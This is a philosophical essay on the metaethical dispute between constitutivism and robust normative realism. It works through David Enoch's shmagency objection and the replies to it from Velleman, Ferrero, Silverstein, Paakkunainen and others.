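# The Shmagency Objection and the Standoff Between Constitutivism and Robust Normative Realism

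## What constitutivists and robust realists claim

Constitutivism and robust realism are rival theories of reasons for action. They belong to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral and other normative claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. Constitutivists hold that reasons for action come from what it is to be an agent, a being that acts, as opposed to one in which movements merely happen. Robust realists hold that truths about reasons are basic and depend neither on what agents want nor on what agents are. David Enoch, who gave robust realism its name, is the best-known critic of constitutivism. In 2006 he imagined a "shmagent", a being that lacks the constitutive features of agency but is otherwise as similar to an agent as possible, and asked what reason anyone has to be an agent rather than a shmagent. Constitutivists have been replying ever since,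 but they disagree about what the right answer is and whether they need to give one.

### Reasons and standards

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. The fact that the ice is thin is a normative reason to stay off the pond, even for a skater who does not care about the danger. "Reason" can also mean what explains a person's conduct, as when the skater went out because she wanted exercise and thought the ice would hold. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls these explanatory reasons motivating reasons and takes them to be psychological states, each made up of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Normative reasons, for Smith, are considerations that justify acting. Constitutivists and realists disagree about normative reasons.

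A standard can classify conduct as correct or incorrect without giving people a reason to comply. For example, a person can know exactly what the standards for a good forgery require and have no reason to meet them. A standard has authority when it gives real reasons to comply. Constitutivists are interested in constitutive standards, which apply to a thing or an activity because of what it is.

Chess is the usual illustration. Someone who moves the pieces about legally but makes no effort at all towards checkmate, or at least a draw, is not really playing chess, as Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, points out. He generalises the point into a definition of a constitutive aim. Where A is a type of attitude or event and G is a goal, A constitutively aims at G if and only if

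(i) every instance of A aims at G, and

(ii) having that aim is part of what makes something an instance of A.

Players have other aims too, and a parent may play a discouraged child intending to lose. Katsafanas answers that the parent is playing a variant of chess in which a further aim overrides the constitutive one. Still, suppose the parent sees a rook move that forces mate in two. It is a good chess move, but whether the parent has reason to make it depends on whether there is any reason to win this game, or to be playing it, and the rules of chess don't settle that.

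Katsafanas derives reasons from aims using a principle he calls Success: if X aims at G, then G is a standard of success for X and generates normative reasons for action. It is hard to deny that an aim sets a standard of success, since anything with an aim can achieve it or fail to. But the claim that the aim also generates reasons is a substantive normative one, and Katsafanas acknowledges that constitutivists have to explain why anyone should accept it or some variant of it.

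### The constitutivist strategy and three versions of it

Constitutivists extend this pattern from particular activities to action as such. They argue that action has some feature that makes it action rather than mere movement, and that this feature determines which exercises of agency are good or bad as exercises of agency. What it would be good to do in this sense is supposed to determine what an agent has reason to do. Constitutivists therefore claim that facts about agency ground facts about reasons, where one fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first and is explained by it. Since every agent has the relevant features, the reasons would apply to every agent, whatever else that agent wanted.

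In *The Magic of Constitutivism* (2015), Smith observes that constitutivists agree that reasons can be derived from features of agency, but disagree about which reasons and which features. Their conclusions range from the instrumental principle alone, which requires agents to take the necessary means to their ends, to most of ordinary morality. They also differ in method. Constitutivists in the tradition of Hume look for an aim present in all action and rely on something like Success. Those in the tradition of Kant think that an aim is too external to the will to support the derivation, and look instead for a principle to which anyone who acts is already committed.

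Christine Korsgaard's Kantian theory starts from the idea that an action belongs to a person as a whole, whereas a twitch or a compulsion is only something going on in her. Self-conscious beings can step back from their desires. A woman who wants both to go for a walk and to go on working needs a principle for choosing between them, perhaps "follow the strongest desire" or "do the honourable thing". Different principles unify her to different degrees. As Katsafanas reconstructs the argument, only Kant's categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on principles that one could will as laws for everyone, fully unifies an agent, and so it governs every action. Korsgaard (2019), in *Constitutivism and the virtues*, adds a second imperative and traces both to her definition of an agent as autonomously efficacious. Efficacy gives rise to the hypothetical imperative, the requirement to take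 the means to one's ends, and autonomy gives rise to the categorical imperative. By conforming to them, a person makes herself into an agent, and into the particular agent she is, which is what Korsgaard means by self-constitution.

Korsgaard requires only that an agent meet these standards to some extent. If she required full compliance, there could be no bad actions, because anything that fell short of the imperatives would not be an action at all. Her argument depends heavily on the claim that no rival principle could unify a person completely. A miser who subordinates everything to money seems to act as one person, and Korsgaard has to show that he does not. She also tries to account for the hypothetical imperative, which many philosophers take for granted. Kant did too, according to *How We Can Be Free*, an article accepted for publication in February 2025, which says he worried about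 how the categorical imperative could be normative for human beings but saw no such difficulty with the hypothetical one. The article rejects this contrast and derives both imperatives from the nature of action as rational causality.

David Velleman's version depends on an aim, self-understanding. He starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. He explains this knowledge by a standing desire to know what one is doing, which people satisfy by forming expectations about their own conduct and then acting as they expect. In Katsafanas's example, a man who knows that he would like some coffee would understand himself if he poured a cup but not if he emptied the pot into the sink, so the desire for self-understanding inclines him to pour the cup. Velleman hypothesises that intentional actions just are the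 behaviour that such self-fulfilling expectations cause. If so, a drive towards self-understanding lies behind every action and is part of what makes it an action, and Success then yields a reason to act in ways that promote self-understanding. The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a better account of how agents know what they are doing would remove its support. Velleman also expects less from his argument than Korsgaard does from hers, since the norms he derives favour morality but do not guarantee it.

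In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Michael Smith (2013) treats agency as a kind of thing with a function. He borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's notion of a goodness-fixing kind, whose nature sets a standard for its members. There are good and bad toasters and burglars because they belong to such kinds, while pebbles and smudges do not. Smith thinks agents also belong to such a kind. In his view, an agent is a being that can realise its final desires (desires for things for their own sake) in the light of its beliefs, so a good agent excels at knowing the world and at realising its final desires in it. So far, the account doesn't limit what an agent may desire. Someone whose only wish is to have fun, and who has fun by torturing a baby, could be an excellent agent.

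Smith closes this gap by adding desires, because the capacity to realise one's desires and the capacity to know the world can conflict. Suppose an agent desires, for its own sake, to believe some proposition. To excel at realising that desire, she must believe the proposition whether or not it is true, but to excel at knowing the world, she must believe it only if it is true. Smith argues that an ideal agent would be free of such conflict if she also had an overriding desire not to interfere with her own exercise of her capacity for knowledge. He calls such desires coherence-inducing. He extends them to the agent's future self and then to other agents, since he regards restricting them to oneself as ad hoc. The extension to other agents introduces morality, but a sceptic will want to reject it because an agent can apparently be free of internal conflict and still care nothing for strangers.

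Smith offers a further argument for it in his 2024 article. He argues that ideal agents do what they have most reason to do robustly rather than by luck. They do so more robustly if they and the other ideal agents around them all desire that everyone have the capacities of agency, and that they themselves not interfere with anyone's exercise of those capacities. These desires of ideal agents then ground reasons for everyone else. Smith claims only that this conception of an ideal agent is better than its Humean rival, and leaves the argument that it is the best one for another occasion. Even this claim is disputed. Michael Bukowski argues that Smith can't show that such desires are constitutive of ideal agency, or that they would matter normatively for all agents if they were. Lindeman defends Smith against Bukowski in *A Limited Defense of Smith's Constitutivism*.

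### Robust realism

Enoch holds that there are "objective, irreducibly normative truths", a formulation Sepielli quotes in his review of *Taking Morality Seriously*. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, classify the view as a non-naturalist form of realism on which people's moral and other normative judgements represent such truths. The truths are objective in that nobody's attitudes make them true, and irreducibly normative in that they are not ultimately truths about psychology, biology or agency. For example, a dog's pain may be a reason to stop treading on its tail. The pain is an ordinary natural fact, but for the robust realist, that it counts in favour of stopping is a further fact, which doesn't consist in anything about the dog, the person treading on it or the nature of action. In *Taking Morality Seriously*, Enoch (2011) says his underlying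 motive is that no other view can vindicate taking morality seriously.

Constitutivists and robust realists both hold that some norms bind people whatever they want. This puts them at odds with internalists about reasons, who hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire or aim that she has or would have after deliberating rationally. Some reasons do depend on what a person wants. If Allen would enjoy a film and Betty would not, he may have a reason to see it that she lacks. Katsafanas tests internalism on a harder case, in which Allen has every motive to murder his uncle, including revenge and an inheritance, and none against it. Most people would still say that he has a reason not to. Robust realists can agree. Constitutivists can too, if the reason follows from a constitutive feature of agency, because Allen cannot lack such a feature in the way that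 he might lack sympathy or fear of prison.

Constitutivists and robust realists disagree about what those norms depend on. Constitutivists think the reason not to murder, if there is one, holds because Allen is an agent, and that if agency had been different, the reasons that come with it might have been different too. Robust realists think the basic truths about reasons would have stayed the same. In their view, reasons apply to agents but don't get their authority from the nature of agents.

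Some philosophers hold a third view, which is easy to confuse with constitutivism, that agents by nature recognise and respond to reasons that exist independently of them. Joseph Raz defends a prominent version of this tracking view. If it is right, one might even learn what reasons there are by studying how agents deliberate, but the view explains agency in terms of reasons rather than the reverse. Similarly, a thermometer by nature responds to temperature, and people learn the temperature by reading it, but the temperature does not depend on the thermometer. A robust realist could accept a tracking view of agency without giving up any part of realism. A constitutivist needs the stronger claim that the nature of agency makes the reasons what they are.

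### Why constitutivism attracts

That stronger claim is appealing because, if true, it would provide universal norms without the irreducible normative truths that robust realists accept. Critics have long found such truths puzzling. J. L. Mackie thought that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and Bernard Williams doubted that a reason with no connection to a person's motives could explain what she does. Katsafanas presents constitutivism as a way to avoid both complaints. Aims and desires are familiar things that even Mackie could accept, and an aim that every agent has can move every agent. Enoch himself, in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, calls the thought natural and attractive because it promises the normativity of practical reasons without metaphysical or epistemological trouble.

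The rabbits in his title come from Eric Wiland, who remarked that people who extract reasons from agency may remind us of people who pull rabbits out of hats. Enoch's shmagent is an attempt to expose the suspected trick. We can ask whether this attempt is fair, and also whether it succeeds in showing that the constitutive standards of agency have no authority of their own. Constitutivists can object that it is unfair because it demands an agency-independent reason, one whose authority does not derive from those standards, when their theory denies that there are any such reasons. The two questions need separate answers because a demand may draw attention to a real gap in a theory even if it is unfair, and may have a good answer even if it is fair.

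## Enoch's shmagency argument, step by step

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) accepts for the sake of argument most of what constitutivists try to prove. He supposes that action has constitutive standards and that some constitutivist has described them correctly. But he denies that this alone would give anyone a reason to meet those standards. His argument has four steps.

1. The constitutive standards of an enterprise give a person a reason to comply only if she has a reason to engage in that enterprise.
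2. Agency is no exception.
3. So the constitutive standards of agency give a person a reason to comply only if she has a reason to be an agent.
4. A reason to be an agent comes either from outside the standards of agency or from inside them. If it comes from outside, constitutivism is not the whole account of normativity. If it comes from inside, constitutivists who appeal to it assume the authority that is in dispute.

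In this argument, an enterprise is any game, practice or institution with its own standards. If the steps are sound, constitutivists cannot explain all reasons for action by appealing to the nature of agency, whichever of its features they choose.

### From standards to reasons

Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, gives an exact statement of the gap that worries Enoch. Suppose that an agent, A, does something because of some consideration, p. We can then make two claims:

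- A's doing it because of p is good as an exercise of agency.
- p is a normative reason for A to do it.

If agency has constitutive standards, some exercises of it will be good by those standards, but nothing obviously follows about normative reasons. Paakkunainen rejects step 3 because she thinks constitutivists can connect these standards to normative reasons without finding a reason to be an agent, but she agrees that games make Enoch's suspicion look reasonable.

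Silverstein's *The Shmagency Question* (2015) describes someone playing chess in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook is the correct chess move, but the player should leave. Reasons from outside the game can even favour bad moves. Paakkunainen imagines a player who has made a bet and will probably lose her home unless she loses the game.

These cases show that the standards of chess don't settle what a player should do. Premise 1 is stronger, because it implies that they give no reason at all to someone with no reason to play. The player in the collapsing building may well have had a reason to play, such as enjoyment, and still have had a slight reason to advance the rook, which the danger outweighed. A proper test of premise 1 needs a game that nobody has any reason to play.

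Paakkunainen invents a game whose object is to steal food from children. The game has its own constitutive standards, which make some thefts better moves than others, and she finds that she cannot stop playing. Yet none of this seems to give her a reason to take the food. She would need some prior, independent reason to obey the game's standards. Constitutivists often say that agency differs from chess in being inescapable, but this game is inescapable for her too, and its standards still appear to have no authority.

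The example isn't entirely neutral, though, because the reasons against taking food from children are so strong that a weak reason in favour would be hard to notice. Anyone who accepts Katsafanas's principle Success, that aims generate reasons, can say that the player has a reason to take the food and much better reasons not to. Paakkunainen considers a reply of this kind but thinks it has drawbacks. Many constitutivists wouldn't want to accept that every aim generates reasons, and if every aim did, many reasons would have nothing to do with the aim of agency.

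When the game is harmless, it is less obvious that the player has no reason to follow its rules. A man who cannot walk past a fence without touching every third railing may have a reason to touch the next one. If he does, it is presumably that he would feel uncomfortable if he didn't, and that discomfort is not part of the rules of his game.

In *Epistemic Schmagency?*, Flowerree objects to Premise 1 on the grounds that people can have reasons to follow the rules of a practice without having any reason to engage in it. Someone who finds herself driving, and can't think why, ought still to keep to the correct side of the road. Someone who takes up croquet on a whim has reason to follow its rules. The driving example does little to weaken the premise, because the reason to keep to the correct side is that other people could get hurt, and a person on the wrong side is still driving. Croquet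 is a better example, since its rules do make it the game it is. But the player presumably expects to enjoy herself, or owes it to the other players not to spoil their game, and either would be a reason from outside the rules. Premise 1 therefore seems defensible, at least for games, as a claim about what constitutive standards contribute on their own.

### Agency as one more enterprise

Enoch extends the point to agency by analogy. Ferrero, who rejects the analogy, notes in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) that two things follow if agency is like chess. The first is that the standards of agency bind only those who have a good enough reason to be agents. The second, which step 4 relies on, is that nobody can work out from those standards alone whether to be an agent, just as nobody can work out from the rules of chess alone whether to play chess.

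Suppose the reason to be an agent comes from outside agency. Constitutivists would then have established only conditional claims, which are, as Silverstein explains, about what someone has reason to do if she has a reason to be an agent. Such claims could be true and worth knowing, since someone with a reason to be an agent could learn from Korsgaard or Velleman what else she had reason to do. But constitutivists could not say what makes it true that she has that reason, and so, in Enoch's words, their strategy "cannot give us the whole story of normativity". Enoch is attacking constitutivism as the most fundamental account of reasons, and a constitutivist with smaller ambitions could accept all of this.

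Velleman thinks the reason to be an agent can come from inside agency. People who pursue self-understanding come to understand themselves better, so the constitutive aim of agency supports its own pursuit. But this gives someone a reason to be an agent only if the aim of self-understanding already gives her reasons, which is what Enoch doubts. Suppose the game of taking food from children had a further rule requiring players to keep playing. Carrying on would then be a good move in the game, but the player would have no more reason to carry on than she had to take the food. Constitutivists should want an aim that supports its own pursuit, since such an aim is at least consistent with itself, but a silly or vicious aim could support its own pursuit too.

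### The shmagent's speech

Enoch has a shmagent reply to Korsgaard, who holds that nobody can act without aiming at self-constitution. The shmagent doesn't dispute this. "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like", he says. Perhaps without that aim he isn't an agent and nothing he does is an action, but he asks why he should be an agent or perform actions. If Korsgaard's reasoning works, he says, it just shows that he doesn't care about agency and action. He is perfectly happy to be a shmagent and to perform "shmactions", which are very similar to actions but lack the aim of self-constitution.

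The speech separates what to call someone from what he has reason to do. Korsgaard can truthfully tell the shmagent that he isn't an agent, but he has already conceded that, and he loses only a label. Flowerree imagines a haphazard chess player giving the same reply to people who tell him he isn't really playing chess.

The shmagent also provides an alternative to agency besides sleep and death. If those were the only alternatives, "Why be an agent?" might seem to be about whether to stay awake or alive. But the shmagent apparently moves, thinks and argues much as agents do, so agency begins to look like one option among several. In his later paper, Enoch makes the resemblance as close as possible, so that a shmagent differs from an agent only in lacking whatever is supposed to generate the reasons.

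Enoch can adapt the shmagent to any version of constitutivism by removing whatever feature is said to be constitutive of agency. Against Velleman, for example, the shmagent would have no drive towards self-understanding. Ferrero points out that constitutivists could not escape by retreating to a broader category. Suppose they said that the choice between agency and shmagency belongs to a more comprehensive enterprise, "uberagency", and that reasons come from its standards instead. Enoch could then imagine "shm-uberagents", who are indifferent to those standards, and he could do the same at every higher level. If the analogy with games holds at all, constitutive standards of any kind will fail to ground unconditional reasons. Enoch expects the point to apply to belief too, so that norms for believing won't come from the nature of belief. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, is less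 sure, since it is not obviously implausible that only those who have beliefs have reasons for belief.

The speech is weakest where the shmagent says that he doesn't care. Indifference doesn't cancel a normative reason, just as it didn't for the skater on thin ice, and a constitutivist can say the same of anyone unmoved by the standards of agency. Flowerree observes that constitutivists are interested in whether norms have authority, whatever anyone cares about. Paakkunainen takes the shmagent to be asking for a normative reason. That question is more troubling, because he could ask it even if he cared a great deal.

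How much depends on the shmagent's being possible? Leffler's reconstruction of the argument makes it essential:

- If constitutivism is true, the conditions of agency that explain our reasons must be inescapable.
- We can escape those conditions.
- So constitutivism is false.

On this version, shmagents show that the conditions are escapable, and constitutivists can answer Enoch completely by showing that nobody can be a shmagent or speak as one. Leffler regards the demand for a reason that comes from outside agency as a secondary addition. The four-step version makes that demand central and doesn't mention shmagents. It fits better with Enoch's later view that the problem remains even if nobody could coherently take up the shmagent's position.

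### Norms that leave no room for doubt

Enoch's choice of opponents partly explains the speech. Paakkunainen identifies Enoch's main targets as Korsgaard and Connie Rosati. Rosati had defended a constitutivist view in 2003 that, as Ferrero describes it, appeals to the motives and capacities constitutive of agency. According to Paakkunainen, Korsgaard and Rosati both hold that a true normative demand must leave no room for plausible doubt about whether it obtains, at least among people who are thinking clearly and know the relevant facts.

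This conception explains why it seemed promising to look for norms in the nature of agency. Suppose a woman wonders why she should keep a promise, and her friend answers, "You value being someone people can trust." She can then ask why that should matter. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard calls this kind of doubt the normative question, and she pictures a person raising it about one commitment after another until she reaches her identity as a rational agent. On Paakkunainen's reading, Korsgaard seems to think that further doubt no longer even makes sense at that point.

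The question "Why be an agent?" expresses doubt about that stopping point. Someone might understand everything Korsgaard says about agency, think about it clearly, and still wonder whether they have any real reason to do what the standards of agency require. If this doubt is plausible, those standards fail the test that Korsgaard and Rosati themselves set. Enoch can therefore argue against them without showing that the question has no answer.

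Other constitutivists can deny that their theory must silence doubters. Paakkunainen observes that well-informed philosophers disagree about most philosophical theories, and that it is unclear why constitutivism, or any other theory, should have to leave them no room for doubt. She also thinks the doubt might subside if constitutivists had a good enough explanation of how agency grounds reasons. Merely saying that a standard is constitutive of agency falls far short of such an explanation. Similarly, someone who is told only that water is H₂O may go on doubting it, and their doubt is little evidence against the chemistry. Enoch therefore has to rely on the claim that agency is relevantly like a game when he argues against constitutivists who don't promise to silence doubters.

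### The 2011 restatement

In *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), Enoch returned to the argument after Velleman and Ferrero had replied to it, and restated its main point without the shmagent. He argues that being constitutive of some enterprise does not give a standard "normatively non-arbitrary status". According to the abstract, even if constitutive norms exist, they may be just as arbitrary as the desires people find themselves with, and so just as unsuitable as a foundation for reasons.

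Enoch turns one of the constitutivists' own arguments against them. They want reasons that don't depend on what people happen to want, because someone who wants to count floor tiles can still sensibly ask whether it is worth doing. But Velleman's constitutive aim of self-understanding is itself a desire, or something like one. If wanting to count tiles doesn't settle whether counting them is worthwhile, why should wanting self-understanding settle whether pursuing it is? Velleman can reply that every agent has this desire, but Enoch doesn't think that helps. If every human being were born wanting to count tiles, it would be no more obvious that anyone had a reason to count them.

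Enoch grants that agency is naturally inescapable for us, but he thinks that inferring "you should φ" from "you inescapably φ", where φ stands for any action, is no better than inferring it from "you actually φ". Flowerree quotes a similar remark, that "because you are a φ-er" is never a good answer to "why should I φ?" Leffler replies that Ferrero uses inescapability only to show that nobody can raise the challenge from outside agency, and leaves constitutivists to explain the authority of norms in some other way. Enoch's remark therefore counts more against constitutivists who treat inescapability as the source of that authority. Leffler reads Korsgaard this way, because she calls agency our "plight" and, on his reading, holds that we are subject to norms because we keep facing choices in which we must act.

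In the later paper Enoch also allows that agency might be special. Paakkunainen reads him as in effect conceding that he has given no positive reason to think the standards of agency must be like those of other enterprises. In 2006 Enoch announced in his subtitle that normativity "won't come from what is constitutive of action", and Ferrero took the objection to apply to every version of constitutivism, whatever its details. But if agency might be an exception, premise 2 is only a presumption, which constitutivists can overturn by showing what makes agency different. *Shmagency Revisited* therefore considers how far the challenge and the replies to it depend on the details of particular constitutivist views.

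The presumption still has some force, because chess and the food game show that being constitutive is not enough for authority. Anyone who says it is enough in the case of agency must explain why. Paakkunainen agrees, but she denies that Enoch has given constitutivists more to do, since they always claimed that agency in particular grounds reasons and so always had to explain how. If she is right, the restated objection identifies the central task of any constitutivist theory but gives no reason to expect the task to be impossible.

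### What the argument does not claim

Enoch leaves open whether there is a reason to be an agent. He says that constitutive norms can matter if people have an independent reason to be agents, as the rules of a game can matter to someone with a reason to play. For example, agents may be able to help one another in ways that nothing else could, and that may be a reason to be one. The standards of agency would then get their authority from this reason.

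Enoch also doesn't need to deny that agency has constitutive standards. As Silverstein emphasises, he is content to suppose that constitutivist accounts of agency are "immune to criticism" and that norms follow from them. He thus differs from critics who object that the nature of agency is too thin to yield any substantive norms. Even a constitutivist who had derived all of morality from the concept of action would have to explain why anyone has a reason to care about being good at action so understood.

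Robust realism doesn't follow either. A robust realist can accept Enoch's four steps and add that the reason to be an agent is an irreducibly normative truth. Someone who thinks all reasons depend on desires can accept them and say that whether a person has a reason to be an agent depends on what she wants. A nihilist can accept them and conclude that, since there are no reasons, the standards of agency have no authority. Enoch has separate grounds for realism, including the thought that normative facts are "just too different" from other facts to consist in them. Paakkunainen points out that Enoch doesn't present the shmagency objection as a version of this thought. If it were one, the question of whether to be an agent would be a distraction, because the same thought would count against every attempt to ground reasons in non-normative facts, including those that have nothing to do with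 agency.

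## Whether asking for a reason to be an agent begs the question

An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that only people who already accept its conclusion would grant. Constitutivists often accuse the shmagent of this. They think all reasons for action come from the nature of agency, so anyone who faults them for not supplying a reason from somewhere else seems to have assumed that constitutivism is false. Whether Enoch does this depends on what kind of reason he is asking for, which the question "Why should I be an agent?" leaves unclear.

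### Three readings of the demand

The question could be a request for any of these:

- an agency-independent reason, whose authority does not derive from the constitutive standards of agency;
- a reason by agency's own standards, meaning something that those standards count in favour of being an agent;
- a reason from any source, meaning something that really does count in favour of being an agent, wherever its authority comes from.

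Suppose Velleman is right that every action aims at self-understanding and that reasons for action come from this aim. An agency-independent reason to be an agent would have to favour being one even if self-understanding had never given anyone a reason to do anything. His theory implies that there is no such reason, and saying so answers anyone who is merely curious. Asking for one begs the question only when the asker counts his failure to provide it against his theory. That is like asking an atheist which of God's commands makes murder wrong, and taking the atheist's silence as proof that atheists can't explain why murder is wrong.

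Asking whether agency's own standards give us a reason to be agents assumes nothing that constitutivists deny. But the question is of little use to Enoch. He would reject a favourable answer such as Velleman's, because it relies on the authority of those standards, which he doubts, and an unfavourable answer may not damage constitutivism.

A request for a reason from any source also seems fair, and more useful to Enoch. A woman can wonder whether she has any reason to keep a promise without having a theory of what reasons are. A realist, a constitutivist and someone who thinks that all reasons depend on desires can each offer her an answer. If people can likewise ask "Why be an agent?" without assuming a theory of reasons, the question doesn't presuppose that constitutivism is false. Velleman and Silverstein both deny that anyone can ask it this way. They think the question is meaningless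 until it is made more specific, and that it then poses no threat to constitutivism.

### Velleman's argument from criteria

Velleman thinks that nobody can understand a "why" question without some idea of what would make an answer correct. "How does one win?" is incomplete because there is no such thing as winning in general. Specifying chess completes the question and also fixes what counts as a right answer, because the rules of chess define winning. Another of his examples, "Is a telephone correct rather than a tree?", has no answer because nothing determines what being correct would mean.

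He applies the point to the shmagent roughly as follows.

1. "Why be an agent?" asks for a correct answer, so something must determine which answers are correct.
2. What determines this depends on what the reasons are meant to be reasons for.
3. If they are reasons for choosing agency, the question is about a choice. Choices are moves in the "game" of agency, so the constitutive standards of agency determine which of them are correct.
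4. So only those standards can supply a reason to choose agency.

The shmagent might protest that he isn't asking about a choice. In a passage Silverstein quotes, Velleman allows that the shmagent may face "alternatoids" rather than alternatives, and want to make a "shmoice" between them. In that case the standards of shmagency would have to settle the matter, if anything could, and the question would no longer be about reasons for action.

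If Velleman's argument is sound, Enoch begs the question, and asking for an agency-independent reason is also unintelligible, like asking how to win at chess by the rules of tennis. Asking for a reason from any source would then be equivalent to asking for a reason by agency's own standards, because there would be no other source.

Enoch replies in *Shmagency Revisited* that the question seems to make perfectly good sense without being tied to any particular aim. He distinguishes "Why should I be an agent rather than a shmagent?" from the same question with "given that I share the aim constitutive of agency" added. The first doesn't sound defective the way the question about the telephone does. He takes this as evidence, though not conclusive, that it is a real question, and so as evidence for a conception of reasons on which it has an answer.

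That a question sounds sensible is only weak evidence that it makes sense. "What is north of the North Pole?" is grammatical, but nothing could answer it. Anyone can explain what is wrong with that question using undisputed facts about directions. To show that Enoch's question is similarly defective, however, Velleman needs his third step, the claim that agency's standards determine which choices are correct, and realists dispute that claim.

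Paakkunainen therefore turns the charge of begging the question back on Velleman. She agrees that someone who asks for reasons has to say what the reasons are for, since reasons to believe something differ from reasons to do it. But she thinks Velleman assumes a further, contentious claim, that only agency's own standards can determine what reasons there are to choose or act. She returns to the chess player who will probably lose his home unless he loses the game. If he asks how to win, only the rules of chess can determine the answer. If he asks which move to make, his home matters more than anything in the rules, even though he needs the rules to know which moves are bad. Velleman has to show that "Why choose agency?" is like the question about how to win rather than the question about which move to make, and Paakkunainen says he offers no argument for this.

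Velleman's defenders could answer that the player's home matters to him as an agent. When he looks beyond chess, he looks to the wider activity of deciding what to do, and perhaps there is nothing wider still. This is a reasonable reply, and it means that the chess example doesn't prove that the standards of agency are subject to anything outside themselves. But it doesn't restore Velleman's argument, which was supposed to show that no other standard could be intelligible. A realist can also offer a criterion, which is that an answer to "Why be an agent?" is correct if it names something that counts in favour of being one. This is uninformative, but so is saying that an answer to a factual question is correct if it is true, and that doesn't make factual questions incomplete.

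Ferrero borrows from Velleman's argument for a more modest purpose, to show that an agent can assess her own agency without vicious circularity. The worry is that she would have to use the standards of agency to decide whether to be an agent, although those standards are valid only if she has reason to be one. Ferrero compares this with justifying a rule of inference. Defending a rule by using that same rule would be circular, but we can test it independently by asking whether it leads to the truth. We can't assess that test in the same way, because it determines what correctness in theoretical reasoning is. He thinks the standards of agency play the same role in practical reasoning. An agent who asks whether to go on being one is asking whether to keep guiding her conduct by these standards, not whether they determine what counts as a correct answer. She can provisionally accept them while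 she finds out.

This removes the circle if agency's standards are the test of correctness in practical reasoning, but it can't be an argument that they are. Ferrero doesn't claim that it is, or that the agent's answer must be yes. He is defending constitutivism against an objection, so he can assume his theory while showing that it doesn't defeat itself. But Velleman needs the same assumption to show that his opponents make no sense.

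### The regress of reasons

Another charge that Enoch begs the question concerns the role that the reason to be an agent is supposed to play. Korsgaard's normative question can start a regress, since people can ask it about any norm and then about each answer. In *Shmagents, Realism and Constitutivism About Rational Norms*, O'Hagan (2014) argues that Enoch's challenge does not form a coherent objection. She concludes that a "questionable foundationalism about justification" underlies both his challenge and the separate worry that all normative judgements might be false. A foundationalist about justification thinks that every justified claim must ultimately rest on something that justifies other claims without needing justification from them. A constitutivist who rejects this view could complain that Enoch begs the question if he expects a reason to be an agent to serve as the foundation.

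Constitutivists themselves, however, drew attention to the regress. Silverstein introduces constitutivism as a theory that promises to end it by finding norms that get their authority from the nature of agency rather than from further norms. Ferrero wrote in 2018 that to establish unconditional norms, constitutivists must show how the regress of requests for external justification stops. Given this promise, it is fair to ask what stops the regress.

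It would be unfair to insist that only another reason could give agency's constitutive norm its authority. A reason to be an agent would be a poor candidate, since people could question its authority too. Silverstein compares the norm to the foundations of a building, which support the rest but are not supported by any part of it or by themselves. If Enoch required every standard to be supported by a reason, he would be begging the question, because no theory on which some standard is basic could satisfy him. But his argument needs only a narrower claim about constitutive standards. He supports that claim with examples of games, which people can find persuasive without holding any general view about regresses.

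### Silverstein's internal and external questions

Silverstein reaches a conclusion similar to Velleman's with a different argument. He distinguishes an internal question, asked by an agent who is deciding whether to remain one, from an external question, asked from outside the standpoint of agency. He thinks that only the internal question makes sense and that it doesn't threaten constitutivism, though the external question would if it were intelligible.

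People often ask the internal question, since they often wonder whether to suspend or end their own agency. They may be deciding whether to take a nap, whether to have a general anaesthetic or a local one, whether to stop at the third martini, or whether to throw themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. Sometimes the right thing to do is to end one's agency. Enoch suggests that this could embarrass constitutivists, because a norm requiring agents to stop being agents would seem to undermine itself.

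Silverstein disagrees. Suppose that all action aims at pleasure and that the correct action is the one that brings the agent most pleasure. People who pursue pleasure too single-mindedly often get less of it, so this norm might well advise an agent to stop deliberating and go to sleep. The advice would get its authority from the norm about pleasure and would not count against it. In the same way, a club's rules can require a member to resign, and she is still following them when she does. On this view, agency's standards have authority over a person because she is already an agent, not because agency is a good thing.

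Ferrero thinks one answer to the internal question would cause trouble, namely that a person is not justified in being an agent at all. If she discovered this, reason would seem to require her to stop responding to reasons at once, including the one she had just discovered, and anything she did about it would still exercise the agency she was supposed to give up. By contrast, a person who decides to sleep or to die can carry out her decision as an agent, by taking the necessary steps. Ferrero suspects that a question with such a paradoxical answer may not be wholly legitimate. But the paradox arises only if the discovery amounts to a reason against being an agent. Someone who finds that she has no reason to hum doesn't have to stop humming. Likewise, someone who found that she had no reason to be an agent, and none not to be, could carry on as before.

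The external question is supposed to come from the shmagent himself. If the shmagent wants a reason for action, Silverstein argues, he is asking for something he can't have, because he isn't capable of action. Squirrels do things, but not for reasons, so it makes no sense to ask what reasons they have. If the shmagent instead wants a reason for shmaction, nobody knows what he means. One could just as well say that rocks perform "ractions" and complain that constitutivists haven't given reasons for those.

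Enoch says that shmagents are very like agents, which suggests that they have reasons of some kind. Silverstein replies that this is inconsistent with Enoch's offer to accept whatever constitutivists say about the nature of agency and attack only the norms they derive from it. Korsgaard and Velleman say that the constitutive features of agency are what enable agents to act for reasons. Without those features, a shmagent would be more like an animal driven by its desires than a person with an unusual outlook, so describing it as nearly an agent rejects their theory of action.

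This is a good objection to the way Enoch describes the shmagent. It is less effective against the question he has the shmagent ask, partly because it assumes a disputed connection between having reasons and being able to reason. Silverstein says it would be ludicrous to insist that a sleeper has a reason to wake up, since nobody wakes up for a reason. But if the sleeper's house is on fire, it is natural to say that there is a reason for her to get out, although she can't respond to it until she wakes. Silverstein could reply that this only describes how bad it would be for her to stay, or what the neighbours have reason to do. But that reply won't persuade someone who thinks that reasons can exist where nobody is in a position to respond to them, as Enoch at times seems to think.

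Another difficulty is that Silverstein first separates the two questions by who asks them and later by whom they are about, and these criteria can classify the same question differently. Paakkunainen imagines a shmagent who can't act but can think, and who takes up philosophy. It reads Enoch, understands what agents are, and asks whether agents have any reason to be agents, though it has no use for the answer. Its question comes from outside agency but is about beings who can certainly have reasons.

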